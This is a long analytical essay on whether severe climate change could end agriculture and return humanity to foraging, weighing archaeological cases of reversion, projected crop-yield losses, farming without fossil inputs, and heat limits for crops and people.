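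Harvests will probably become less reliable as a result. UBC Magazine's *Climate change is making rollercoaster harvests the new normal* reports that once-in-a-century crop failures could come every decade by 2100. Richerson and colleagues guessed at the same tenfold increase for ice-age weather, which is a reason not to dismiss Gowdy altogether. But in modern statistics a failure is a shortfall from a very high average, whereas the 2001 paper was about farmers who could not live on what they grew. Farmers in the Sahel and the Australian wheat belt already work with much more erratic rainfall than farmers in Iowa or France.

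Heat can kill crops even when the weather is steady, but that argument doesn't depend on evidence from the Pleistocene. The possibility that the Atlantic currents fail doesn't depend on it either, although such a failure is the most likely way for a warming world to undergo something like the abrupt climate jumps recorded in Greenland ice.

### Whether foragers would take up farming again

If the climate stays steady enough for crops, Gowdy's argument rests on his other two reasons, which look too weak to support it. He is right that modern grains depend on people. Wild wheat ears shatter when ripe and scatter their seed, while farmed wheat keeps its seed until someone threshes it. According to The Climate Chronicles, a podcast on climate history, gatherers brought home the ears that had not yet shattered and spilled some of the grain near their villages, which spread the plants that held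 on to their seed. Farmed wheat would soon vanish from abandoned fields, and maize would vanish faster.

A crop dies out only if everyone stops sowing it. Even then, wild relatives of wheat, barley and rice would probably survive somewhere, and foragers could start farming again from those, as the first farmers did. Starting again with potatoes and other root crops would be even easier.

The claim that foragers would not choose farming conflicts with the second half of the paper from which Gowdy took his premise. Richerson and colleagues describe a "competitive ratchet". Farmers get more food from each piece of land than foragers do, so they become more numerous, and over time they buy out, absorb or drive away their neighbours. Farming can spread this way from a single place without anyone choosing it for its own sake. This is what Richerson and colleagues mean by compulsory, and it would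 apply to any future climate that allowed crops.

Farming can take thousands of years to replace foraging. Foragers held on to most of western North America and Australia until Europeans arrived. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) says that the first farmers of the Fertile Crescent multiplied at about the same rate as foragers in western North America, and that farming's advantage is hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene. Farming took about five thousand years to spread from the Levant to Britain. A world that lost farming completely might therefore have little of it for several thousand years, even in a climate as favorable as the Holocene's.

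### Peoples who gave up farming

A few farming peoples have gone back to wild food, but Gowdy's example, the Natufians of the Levant, is probably not one of them. By about 13,000 years ago, at the end of the ice age, warmer and wetter weather and rising carbon dioxide had made wild grasses so plentiful that the Natufians could settle in villages for part of the year, store grain in pits and bake bread. When the Younger Dryas came, they went back to a wandering life. Gowdy says they had "started down the path to agriculture" and abandoned it.

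The Natufians had given up village life, but the grain they ate had been wild, so they probably had no farms to give up. Archaeologists disagree about what happened next. Some think the worsening climate pushed the Natufians towards farming, and that they first tried sowing during the cold spell because wild grain was getting scarce. Richerson and colleagues think this unlikely. In their view, people simply ate less plant food and the cold delayed farming by about 1,300 years, after which surviving tools and customs gave the region a head start. Neither view gives an example of farmers becoming foragers.

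According to Stevens and Fuller's *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012), farming partly failed in Neolithic Britain. Cereals arrived in about 4000 BC but did not last. Between 3300 and 1500 BC, Britons lived largely by herding, and their population fell. Stevens and Fuller think a change in climate triggered this. Crops became common again in the Middle Bronze Age.

Their evidence is more than 700 radiocarbon dates on the remains of crops and edible wild plants. If dated grains become rare in some period while wild foods remain common, people were probably growing less grain. Dating the remains themselves avoids an earlier error, in which archaeologists assigned some grains to early sites when the grains had slipped down from later layers. But the method gives a national average, and Scottish remains suggest that the importance of cereals varied by district. Even if Britain did lose most of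 its cereals for 1,800 years, it kept its cattle, so it did not fully return to life before farming.

The best-documented full reversion from farming to foraging is that of the Mlabri, a people of a few hundred who until recently foraged in the hills of northern Thailand. Hiroki Oota and colleagues, in *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* (2005), compared Mlabri DNA with that of nearby farming peoples. Every Mlabri they tested had the same mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. The researchers concluded that a tiny group, perhaps including only one woman, founded the Mlabri some 500 to 800 years ago.

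The DNA indicates that the Mlabri had few founders but not directly how those founders got their food, so Oota and colleagues also drew on language and legend. The Mlabri speak a language related to that of the Tin Prai, a neighbouring farming people. The Tin Prai tell a story about two children whom villagers expelled and sent downriver on a raft, and who escaped into the forest and foraged there. Nothing in the story or the genes suggests a change of climate.

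Climate did matter on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) describes how Polynesian settlers arrived around 1500 with tropical crops that would not grow in the cold. Their descendants, the Moriori, numbered only about 2,000, had no contact with anyone else, and lived on seals, shellfish, fish and seabirds. Potatoes grew well after outsiders brought them in the nineteenth century, so the islands were farmable, but the Moriori had lacked a suitable crop.

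Foragers also replaced farmers in some places on the mainland. Richerson and colleagues mention the Great Basin of the western United States as one example. Villagers there, in what is now Utah, grew maize for about a thousand years and stopped around 1300.

### States that fell while farming went on

Gowdy lists the Akkadian Empire, Old Kingdom Egypt, the Harappan cities of the Indus valley and the Classic Maya among the ancient societies that drought helped to bring down. Kings, tax collectors, cities and long-distance trade all disappeared, and many people died or moved away, but farming continued in each region.

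The Akkadian Empire collapsed shortly after 2200 BC. On the plains of northern Mesopotamia, where crops depended on rain, people abandoned towns, some for about three centuries. Some people moved south and others probably took up herding. But farmers in the irrigated south kept farming, and within about a century a new empire ruled from Ur. In Egypt, peasants kept planting along the Nile through more than a century of weak government between the Old and Middle Kingdoms.

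The Maya abandoned most of the large cities of their southern lowlands in the ninth and tenth centuries AD. Chichen Itza, in the drier north, became powerful at about the same time. The Spanish who arrived in the sixteenth century found Maya villagers growing maize. Several million people speak Mayan languages today, and many of them still grow maize.

In Gowdy's own account, people in early Mesopotamia also came to depend more on grain as the region dried out between about 5,500 and 4,500 years ago. The marshes that had supplied fish, birds and wild plants shrank, and people crowded into the places that still had water. He describes something similar on the Nile, where a drier climate made people farm harder and the crowding helped to create the first states. He uses these cases to show how fragile states are, and they are good evidence for that. But they come close to being evidence against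 the idea that a worsening climate turns farmers into foragers.

Archaeologists may be missing some reversions from farming to foraging, because a family that moves into the forest and lives on roots and game leaves almost nothing behind. The Mlabri's reversion came to light only because geneticists could test their living descendants. Small groups may therefore have reverted far more often than the handful of known cases suggests. A whole region where foragers replaced farmers would be easier to notice, and the Great Basin is one of very few candidates.

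### From one valley to the whole world

The known reversions involved a few hundred or a few thousand people who had enough wild food within reach. A dense population does not have that option. If the world's wild plants and animals can feed only some 5 million people, almost everyone alive today would starve without farming. They would plant whatever they could in whatever soil they had, and give up only when the crops died. The local cases are therefore weak evidence of how billions of people would behave. They are a better guide to a much later stage, when a small number of survivors are living in a landscape full of game and some groups might well drift into foraging because it is easier.

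In each local case, crops could also return from farmers elsewhere. British farmers in the Bronze Age could get seed and ideas from the Continent, and the Chatham Islands got potatoes. If farming failed everywhere at once, survivors would have to start again from wild plants, so the loss would probably last much longer than the 1,800 years for which Britain neglected cereals.

The ancient cases also overstate the danger because early farmers in any one region had only a few crops, and nothing to replace them with if those failed. Today potatoes, maize, wheat, rice, millet and cassava grow on several continents, in climates from the edge of the Arctic to the equator, and smallholders keep seed for many more crops. The Moriori would have remained farmers if they had had even a small supply of suitable tubers. But billions of people now rely on fuel, fertiliser and grain from far away, as Akkadian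 peasants did not, so a failure in one region can harm many others.

The hardest thing to learn from the past is how likely all farming regions are to fail together. Suppose the world has ten farming regions, each with an even chance of losing its crops for good. The chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand if their fates are independent, but one in two if a single cause determines them all. The ancient collapses were regional, so the record consists almost entirely of cases in which farming survived elsewhere. Greenhouse warming affects every region at once, though it helps some cold regions while harming hot ones. Whether it could ruin the coldest farmland along with the hottest depends on how much heat and drought crops can stand. Archaeology has no evidence on that, because no one has ever farmed in a world 3 °C warmer than the Holocene.

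## How much food a warmer world could grow

Researchers estimate crop yields in a hotter world in two ways. Some study how past weather affected harvests and apply the pattern to the temperatures they expect. Others use computers to simulate how crops would grow in a future climate. Both methods predict lower maize yields, but they give different results for wheat, which many cold countries would depend on if hotter ones could no longer farm.

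### What past harvests show

A statistical study needs harvest records from many places over many years. By comparing each county's maize yields in hotter and cooler years, across thousands of counties, researchers can estimate how much each very hot day reduces yields. The records reflect what farmers actually did, including their mistakes, but they don't cover weather that hasn't happened yet. They also make the effect of carbon dioxide hard to estimate, because it has risen almost equally everywhere.

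The largest recent study of this kind came out in Nature in June 2025. Andrew Hultgren, an environmental economist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues gathered yields of cassava, maize, rice, sorghum, soya beans and wheat in 12,658 regions, according to Viglione's *Staple crops yields face ‘substantial losses’ in warming world* (2025), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief. Stanford University's *Climate change reduces crop yields worldwide even with adaptation* (2025) reports that the regions lie in 55 countries and that the crops supply two-thirds of humanity's calories.

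Most earlier researchers had assumed either that farmers would not adapt at all or that they would adapt perfectly. Hultgren's team instead measured how much farmers adapt. If two regions whose climates and usual yields are similar go through the same hot season, and one loses less of its crop, the team counts the difference as adaptation. It does not need to know whether the farmers changed their seed, sowing dates or watering.

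With moderate emissions, the team projects that yields in 2098 will be 12.7% lower than without further warming if farmers do not adapt, and 11.2% lower if they do. Adaptation and rising incomes offset only about an eighth of the loss. With very high emissions they offset about a third, but yields are still 24% lower.

Each degree of warming cuts food production by about 554 trillion kilocalories (kcal) a year. The researchers express this as 120 kcal per person per day, or 4.4% of what people now eat. These figures are consistent only if about 12.6 billion people share the loss, so the researchers seem to have used the large future population in their pessimistic development scenario. Shared among today's 8.2 billion people, the loss would be about 185 kcal per person per day.

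The richest farming regions lose the most, because farmers there have chosen the highest-yielding varieties and would have to give up some yield to get hardier ones. With moderate emissions, adaptation reduces the projected loss only from 21.0% to 20.8% in North America, but from 16% to 11.6% in Africa. This pattern is bad for countries that import grain, but mildly reassuring about the survival of farming, since many African smallholders depend little on trade or machines. The very poorest regions, many of which rely on cassava, do badly too. Stanford University projects a 28% loss there with very high emissions, compared with 41% in the richest regions.

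Solomon Hsiang, a senior member of the team, said that 3 °C of warming would be like everyone giving up breakfast. Teixeira and Trembath, in *Will Climate Change Really Take Away Our Breakfast?*, object that the losses are relative to a world without further warming, not to today's harvests. If yields keep growing as they have for sixty years, they will nearly double by 2098, and even a 15.6% loss would leave them more than 50% above today's. Both critics write for the journal of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that is optimistic about technology, but they are right about the comparison. Survivors of a collapse could not count on that growth, however, because much of it would come from seed companies and fertiliser plants they no longer had.

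The team's central estimate, including the benefit to crops of extra carbon dioxide, is a loss of 15.6% under very high emissions and 5.9% under moderate emissions. The larger losses of 24% and 11.2% probably leave out that benefit. Teixeira and Trembath note that the middle 90% of the simulations for very high emissions range from a loss of 45.7% to a gain of 41%.

Hultgren's team found that crop losses grow almost in proportion to warming, but *Climate change impacts on crop yields across temperature rise thresholds* reports that each degree does more damage above certain thresholds. Wheat yields fall 6.1% per degree up to 2.38 °C of warming and 8.2% per degree beyond that. Rice yields fall 1.1% per degree up to 3.13 °C and 7.1% per degree beyond that. If this is right, projections based on the first two or three degrees would understate the damage at 4 or 5 °C.

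### Simulating a growing crop

A process model simulates a crop's growth day by day. It uses each day's temperature, sunshine and rain to calculate how much the leaves photosynthesise, how much water the roots can draw, and how much closer the plant gets to maturity. The yield is the grain that has built up by harvest. Warmth makes plants mature faster, so they have fewer days to fill their grain in a hot year. Researchers can run the model at temperatures no farmer has experienced, and can change the carbon dioxide level while keeping everything else the same. However, the model leaves out any hazard that nobody has written equations for.

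Jägermeyr, Müller and colleagues (2021) published the latest full comparison of these models in *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier*. They ran twelve crop models with output from five climate models on a worldwide grid of cells up to 55 kilometres across, assuming that farmers would not change their methods. Ruane, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Non‐Linear Climate Change Impacts on Crop Yields May Mislead Stakeholders*, sorted results from nearly the same set of models by amount of warming instead of by date.

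| Crop | Average change by 2069–2099 with very high emissions | Middle half of the model runs | Best or worst point up to 3.5 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | −24% | −38% to −7% | Falls throughout, to −16% at 3.5 °C |
| Wheat | +18% | −2% to +39% | Highest at 3.5 °C, at +12% |
| Soya beans | −2% | −21% to +17% | Highest at 2.5 °C, at +10% |
| Rice | +2% | −15% to +12% | Highest at 3 °C, at +9% |

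The late-century averages correspond to 3.4 to 5.9 °C of warming, depending on the climate model. This range includes most of the 3 to 4 °C Gowdy expects by 2100 and extends well beyond it. The four changes add up to a loss of only about 5% when weighted by the calories each crop supplies today.

I would not put much weight on that 5%. In the previous comparison, from 2014, maize gained 1% on average under very high emissions. That average moved by 25 percentage points in seven years and could easily move again. Jägermeyr and colleagues attribute most of the change to better crop models, which are more sensitive to heat and give the plant less benefit from carbon dioxide. Results also still differ more between crop models than between climate models, and crop models account for 69% of the variance in the maize results.

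In *Limited reducibility of CMIP6 ensemble size to bracket crop climate impacts globally* (August 2026), Folberth, Baklanov and colleagues asked whether five climate models are enough. They trained a fast machine-learning substitute for one crop model and ran it with up to 29 climate models. They needed 22 to 29 climate models to cover the full range of maize and winter wheat yields in every region. Even a set chosen to span the range of temperatures could miss around half the range of winter wheat yields in the worst-covered region. The five-model averages therefore probably hide some bad outcomes and some good ones. Differences between crop models add further uncertainty, since the study used only one.

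### Carbon dioxide and the dispute over wheat

Wheat, rice and soya beans photosynthesise faster when the air holds more carbon dioxide. Maize and sorghum concentrate the gas inside their leaves, so extra carbon dioxide helps them less, and mostly by reducing the water they lose. In the models that Jägermeyr and colleagues compared, the rise in carbon dioxide by 2099 adds about 19% to the yield of rain-fed maize, 33% to wheat, 37% to rice and 48% to soya beans. Without a further rise in carbon dioxide, about 5 °C of warming over the fields cuts maize yields by 30% and wheat yields by 15%, so the global gain for wheat depends on that rise.

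Field experiments broadly support effects of this size, but the models differ widely. Extra carbon dioxide also makes many crops less nutritious. Plants that are short of nitrogen cannot make full use of the extra carbon dioxide, so farmers without fertiliser would probably benefit much less.

In a study covered by Farming Portal's *Heat and drought are quietly hurting global crop yields*, David Lobell of Stanford estimates that world yields of barley, maize and wheat are already 4 to 13% lower than they would have been without climate change. In most cases, that loss was larger than the yield gain from extra carbon dioxide.

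Wheat yields rise in 73% of the runs that Jägermeyr and colleagues made with very high emissions. Hultgren's team gives wheat only a 3.8% chance of a gain with similar emissions, even after allowing for the benefit of extra carbon dioxide. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change*, which pools other published simulation results, also shows losses. Its median loss per degree of warming is 3.7% for wheat, 7.1% for maize, 4.0% for soya beans and 2.3% for rice. It seems safer to plan for a moderate loss of wheat than for a gain of 18%.

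### Heat, water and pests

Process models seem to understate the damage from bad weather. *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes* compares 13 of them with real harvests. The models generally show yields falling in heat or drought, but by too little. *Global crop models underestimate how rice responds to extreme heat* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a comparison of seven models with 214 observations from experiments that warmed real fields. Yields in the fields fell 8.1% per degree of warming, compared with 3.8% in the models.

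Most of the models leave out insects, plant diseases and ozone pollution. They also handle waterlogging badly, although heavy rain can starve roots of oxygen and destroy a whole crop in low-lying fields. In *New Understanding of Climate Change and Food Systems*, a review for a network of crop modellers, Rosenzweig, Mencos Contreras and colleagues (2026) expect pests to spread and breed more generations each year. Pests should increase most in the middle and high latitudes, which include the cold farmland that would gain most from warming. Heat will also limit the hours farm workers can spend outdoors, especially in South-East Asia and Africa.

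One modelling study cited in a review by Rosenzweig and colleagues projects that drought will reduce the four main crops by an average of under 2% worldwide by 2050, although some countries could lose more than 20%. Other studies in the review project much larger local losses from climate change as a whole. Wheat in Ethiopia could lose 36 to 40% by 2050, and wheat in North Sinai and the Zagros region of Iran could lose 60 to 88% late in the century. In the study of Sinai and the Zagros, extra irrigation, better use of nitrogen and sowing in early November raised yields by 30 to 50%. Even with a 50% increase, a field that had lost 88% of its yield would produce less than a fifth of what it does now.

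### Moving the fields

Neither Hultgren's team nor Jägermeyr's accounted for farmers replacing a failing crop with a different one or ploughing new land further north. Farmers routinely do both, and Teixeira and Trembath note that maize and soya beans are already moving north in the United States. They also quote an estimate from Hultgren's paper that such moves, together with changes in trade, cut the economic harm by around 55%.

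In hot, dry places, farmers could switch to hardier crops. Rosenzweig and colleagues say sorghum and cowpeas use water up to 30% more efficiently than the major cereals. Vegetables look less promising, since average yields of tomatoes, okra, African eggplant and amaranth all fell in a study across Africa.

Some land would have no obvious replacement crop. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* cites an estimate that by 2100 up to 30% of world food crop production could face a climate in which no major cropping exists today. That would be a disaster for the countries concerned. By the same estimate, at least 70% of production would stay in climates where people already farm, even if no one moved.

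New farmland further north would not fully replace what the tropics lost. Gowdy is right that many northern soils are poor, and the title of *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* describes another problem. New fields usually replace forest or grassland, and clearing that land releases more carbon. But Hultgren's team expects some regions of Canada, Russia and China to gain from warming, and any one of those countries could grow far more food than foragers could gather from the whole Earth.

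### Several bad harvests at once

Average yields don't show the risk of harvests failing in several of the main grain regions in the same year. Rosenzweig and colleagues say researchers have not studied this risk enough. Trade normally makes up for one bad harvest, but a few large exporters supply most of the traded grain, and governments tend to ban exports when they fear a shortage.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, say that the world's food reserves would typically last four to seven months. If harvests fell by 20% everywhere, those reserves could cover the gap for between 20 months and almost three years if countries shared them. Countries probably would not share them, and many poor people would starve well before the reserves ran out. Several failed harvests in a row could kill hundreds of millions of people, but farmers could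 sow again as soon as the weather improved. Carrying capacity would fall permanently only if bad years became so common that farmers could no longer live on the average harvest.

### Yields without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

All these projections assume that farmers can still buy fertiliser, fuel and seed. Nitrogen is the input they would miss most. Plants need it to make protein but cannot take it directly from the air, and before the twentieth century farmers got it from manure, beans and clover, or by resting the land. Vaclav Smil estimated around 2000 that fertiliser made by the Haber-Bosch process fed about 40% of humanity, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48% in 2008. At those shares, between three and four billion of today's people would go unfed without fossil fuels, unless survivors could make the fertiliser another way or the world changed how it uses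 its crops.

Moersdorf and colleagues tried to estimate what fields would yield if a solar storm, a nuclear war, a cyberattack or an extreme pandemic destroyed the world's electricity grids. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and collected data on the yield of wheat, maize, rice and soya beans in each. They then fitted an equation of this form for each crop:

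ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

μ is the expected yield. Each x describes something about the cell, such as how much nitrogen and pesticide farmers use there, how much of the land they irrigate, whether they have machines, and what the climate and soil are like. Each β measures how strongly that factor affects yield. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply: raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the yield by e to the power β₁. The researchers fitted the equations to 80% of the cells and checked them against the other 20%.

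They then changed the inputs to match the disaster. In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their tractors, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and no powered irrigation. After that, they have no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide, and their only manure comes from the cattle that pull the ploughs.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
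|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%. Africa would lose only about 26% on average, because many of its farmers already use few of these inputs.

The true losses would probably be larger. The equations leave out the supply of seed, and many farmers buy new seed every year, especially for maize. They also overestimate yields in the places where yields are lowest today, which are the best guide to farming without inputs. An earlier estimate, based on pre-industrial yields, put the loss at 60%. However, fields with plenty of fertiliser also tend to have the best seed and the best-trained farmers, so the equations may overstate how much fertiliser itself raises yields.

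Labour would also be a problem. The researchers assume that one draught animal can work five hectares. At that rate, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need 300 million animals. That is about a fifth of the world's cattle, but hardly any have pulled a plough, and few farmers in rich countries know how to train them.

### How many people the fields could feed

These percentages allow a rough estimate of how many people farming could support after both kinds of loss:

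people fed = H × (1 − w) × u × (1 − c) × (1 − i) / E

- H is the world's crop harvest, about 15 quadrillion kcal a year. Cereals supply about 10 quadrillion (3 billion tonnes at some 3,400 kcal per kilogram), and oil crops, sugar, roots, fruit and vegetables supply the rest.
- w is the share lost as seed, in storage, in milling and as waste. A third is a reasonable guess.
- u is the share of the remaining calories that reaches people as food. It is 1 if people eat all the crops themselves.
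- c is the loss from climate change, and i is the loss from the lack of inputs.
- E is what one person needs in a year. At 2,250 kcal a day, midway between the usual recommendations for women and men, that is about 820,000 kcal.

With current crop use, u is about 0.59. Emily Cassidy and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2013 that people eat 55% of crop calories directly and feed 36% to livestock, which return only about 12% of that as meat, milk and eggs. The other 9% goes to fuel and industry.

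With no losses from climate or missing inputs, the formula gives 7.2 billion people for today's use of crops. This is a little below the real population, as expected, because the formula leaves out fish and animals that live on grass. If people ate all the crops themselves, the figure would be 12.2 billion.

| Climate loss (c) | Loss from lack of inputs (i) | People fed if none of the crops go to livestock or fuel | People fed with today's use of crops |
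|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.2 billion | 7.2 billion |
| 11% | None | 10.8 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 11% | 48% | 5.6 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 24% | 48% | 4.8 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 24% | 60% | 3.7 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 24% | 75% | 2.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The 11% and 24% are the losses Hultgren estimates for moderate and very high emissions. Current policies imply warming close to the moderate case. The last row shows the result if every field on Earth had the 75% loss that Moersdorf and colleagues expect only in the worst places.

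After a collapse, nobody would make biofuel, and hungry people would eat most of the grain now fed to pigs and chickens. The true figure would therefore be closer to the larger one in each row, though working animals would need some of the grain. Around 1915, American farmers used about a quarter of their cropland to feed horses and mules.

Multiplying the two losses may make the estimates too high, because each loss could make the other worse. A hot, dry summer does much more damage on a farm whose pumps have stopped, and a crop short of nitrogen gains less from carbon dioxide. The formula also assumes that food reaches everyone who needs it, which would not happen without lorries and ships. The estimates are therefore upper limits on how many people farming could support, and the number of survivors in the first years would be much lower.

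Farmers in 1800 fed about a billion people, probably on less than a third of today's cropland. As a rough estimate, the same methods on all of today's cropland would feed more than three billion, if farmers could keep that much land fertile. Harrison Brown's figure of 5 billion therefore seems less far-fetched, though still high.

Even the smallest number in the table, 1.4 billion, is more than 250 times as many people as foraging ever fed. For farming to support only 5 million people, the world harvest would have to fall by 99.96%, assuming they ate everything they grew. No projection up to 5 °C of warming shows a loss close to that, although percentage losses measured over the first few degrees would not show whether crops die at some higher temperature.

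Five million survivors would also need only about 1.8 million hectares of land, an area smaller than Wales and about a thousandth of the world's present cropland. This assumes a yield of one tonne of grain per hectare, which is poor by modern standards. With the same third taken off for seed and waste, a hectare would feed nearly three people.

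## Heat limits and abrupt climate shifts

Halstead looked for studies of how much warming would end farming worldwide, found none, and made a rough estimate of his own.

### The temperature at which crops die

Wheat, rice and maize die at between 42 and 47 °C, usually after one to five days. Above about 35 °C, the leaves of wheat, rice and soya beans take up so much oxygen in place of carbon dioxide that the wasteful reaction with oxygen outpaces photosynthesis. Few such plants survive long spells above 40 °C, and Halstead took 40 °C as the lethal limit for all the main crops.

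He chose two places in each of five regions that together grow 70% of the world's cereals. For each place, he took the average daily high in every month and worked out how much local warming would push it past the limit for eight months of the year, since no major crop needs longer than that to grow. He then used a map from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to estimate how much global warming would produce that much local warming. The global figure is usually smaller than the local one because land warms faster than the sea and the far north warms fastest.

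| Place | Local warming that makes eight months lethal | Global warming needed | Global figure if Halstead is 6 °C too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochi, southern India | 9 °C | 9 °C | 3 °C |
| New Delhi | 10 °C | 10 °C | 4 °C |
| Houston | 15 °C | 10 °C | 4 °C |
| Málaga, southern Spain | 15 °C | 10 °C | 4 °C |
| Guangzhou, southern China | 11 °C | 11 °C | 5 °C |
| Calgary | 31 °C | 15 °C | 9 °C |
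| Edinburgh | 24 °C | 20 °C | 14 °C |
| Moscow | 34 °C | 20 °C | 14 °C |
| Yakutsk, Siberia | 59 °C | 30 °C | 24 °C |
| Shenyang, north-eastern China | 31 °C | 31 °C | 25 °C |

Halstead did not expect any of his figures to be off by more than 6 °C either way, and the last column shows the results if they are off by the full 6 °C in the pessimistic direction. He concluded that burning all the recoverable fuel, which would most likely cause 7 °C of warming, would be disastrous but would not come close to destroying farming worldwide. He also struggled to think of a realistic case in which climate change cut food output by more than half. The few models that extend to 6 °C of warming project yield losses of 20 to 50%. His main reservation was that the climate might change abruptly.

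### Checking the estimate

Halstead's method uses average highs, but crops die on the hottest days. For Málaga, he noted that the hottest days of a month run about 6 °C above its average high, but he seems to have left this allowance out for India. New Delhi's eighth-hottest month is March, when the average high is about 30 °C. Ten degrees of local warming would raise that average to 40 °C and the hottest days to around 45 °C. Including the allowance would lower his warming limit for New Delhi from 10 °C to about 4 °C. However, his 40 °C limit for crops is too low, because the main crops can tolerate 2 to 7 °C more than that. The two errors may roughly cancel.

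New Delhi's average high in May is already about 40 °C, which makes May a lethal month by Halstead's rule. Yet the plains around the city are some of the most productive farmland in the world. Farmers there sow wheat in November, harvest it in April and plant rice when the monsoon arrives. Farmers can schedule crops around a few lethal months, at least where there is enough water to grow them in the cooler months.

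The eight-month rule works less well in the north. In Moscow and Edinburgh, the eight hottest months also have most of the year's daylight. If March to October became lethal, farmers would be left with winter, when the sun stays low and is up for only seven to ten hours a day, so crops would grow very slowly at any temperature. By Halstead's figures, Moscow's summers become lethal with about 13 °C of local warming, or roughly 8 °C globally. Farmers would then depend on spring and autumn, which would shrink with further warming, so Moscow's true limit is probably some way below 20 °C.

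Another reason Shenyang's figure looks too high is that it implies north-eastern China would warm no faster than the world as a whole. If the region warmed 1.5 times as fast as the global average, as Halstead assumed for Málaga, its limit would fall from 31 °C to about 21 °C.

Water matters more than any of these corrections. Air can hold about 6 or 7% more vapour for each degree of warming. If relative humidity stayed the same, 10 °C of warming would nearly double how strongly the air draws moisture from leaves and soil. Global rainfall would grow much less, by perhaps 1 to 3% per degree. Plants lose less water when the air holds more carbon dioxide, but probably not by enough to close that gap. Crops can fail from lack of water long before the heat kills them, although Halstead is right that no climate model predicts an end to rain. Pests and poor northern soils, which he also left out,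 would lower the figures further.

Still, the hot and cold places differ so much that most of these corrections don't erase the gap. In the one-in-six case where burning all the fuel brings 9.5 °C of warming, if every figure in the table is 6 °C too high, six of the ten places lose their crops. Edinburgh, Moscow, Yakutsk and Shenyang keep theirs, though Edinburgh and Moscow would be close to losing them once daylight is counted. Any one of these four regions could support more people than foraging ever fed.

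### The dispute over 15 °C

Halstead wrote his report as research for *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book about humanity's long-term prospects. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, reproduces the book's passage on 7 to 10 °C of warming, where MacAskill says that the tropics would suffer enormous harm and that "it's hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". He writes that temperate regions would do better and that land that is now frozen would become available. Elsewhere, his best guess is that farming would remain possible even at 15 °C, because "the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions".

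Halstead's table only weakly supports that sentence. At 15 °C, crops fail in six of the ten places, and Halstead writes that this much warming would destroy farming in North America. MacAskill can still claim three regions out of five (Europe, China and Russia) if one city where crops survive is enough to count its whole region.

The philosopher Émile Torres attacked the claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, 2022). Timothy Lenton, who directs the Global Systems Institute at the University of Exeter, told Torres that it was "complete nonsense" and that even 3 °C would create major problems by shifting the zones that suit people and crops. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, told Torres that 10 °C would eventually cause a mass extinction and expose billions of people to lethal heat. *Longtermists are an existential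 risk* (2022), a blog post that quotes both replies, adds that extremes cause the deaths, while forecasts describe averages.

A reader of Torres's article made the best agricultural objection. MacAskill's figures come from a 2015 risk assessment, and according to the reader, the main risk it identified was heat during flowering. Grain fails to form when temperatures reach roughly 30 to 34 °C in those few days, so a maize plant can survive the summer and produce nothing. Any argument that relies only on lethal limits has a serious fault because it overlooks these losses.

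Replacing 40 °C with 32 °C in Halstead's method, though, would set the limit too low. By that measure, Kochi would lose its farming after 1 °C of further warming, yet farmers around the city grow rice where average highs already run between about 30 and 33 °C. Rice flowers for a week or two and opens its flowers in the morning, and a well-watered field is cooler than the air above it. Farmers can also time their sowing so that the crop flowers in the coolest part of its season. The practical limit for a hot region must lie between 32 °C and 40 °C, and it depends a good deal on water.

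Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, objects more generally that MacAskill set out to discuss whether climate change could make civilisation collapse, but answered the easier question of whether large-scale farming would stay possible. Kemp is right that these questions are different, but the one about farming is the one that matters for whether people would go back to foraging.

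Kemp's point about extinctions is a bigger problem for Gowdy's argument than for MacAskill's. Kemp cites a 2021 analysis that found 5.2 °C of warming would probably cause a mass extinction, even without the other damage that people do. Foragers depend on wild plants, game and fish. Farmers can choose hardy crops, water them and keep animals away, but wild plants don't get this care. Warming severe enough to end farming everywhere would probably also destroy much of the wild food that Gowdy's survivors would need.

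### How much heat a body can stand

Heat might kill people before it killed their crops. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat and has to pass it to the air through the skin, which normally stays at 35 °C or slightly below. Wet-bulb temperature is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it, so it measures how far evaporation can cool a wet surface. If the wet-bulb temperature rises above 35 °C, the skin can no longer lose heat to the air, regardless of sweat, wind or fitness. The body then warms steadily until it reaches a lethal core temperature of 42 or 43 °C.

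Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used this to estimate how much warming people could survive. They found that in most places the highest wet-bulb temperature of the year is 26 or 27 °C, and it never passes 31 °C anywhere, because very warm, humid air rises and sets off storms that cool the ground. They calculated that these peaks would have to rise by 5 °C before some places reached 35 °C, and by 8.5 °C before a typical place did. In their climate model, the peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, since the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the world. Dividing by 0.75 gives about 7 °C of global warming for the first uninhabitable zones, and 11 to 12 °C for such zones to cover the places where most people live today. They measured warming from the climate of the 2000s, so both figures are nearly 1 °C higher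 relative to pre-industrial times.

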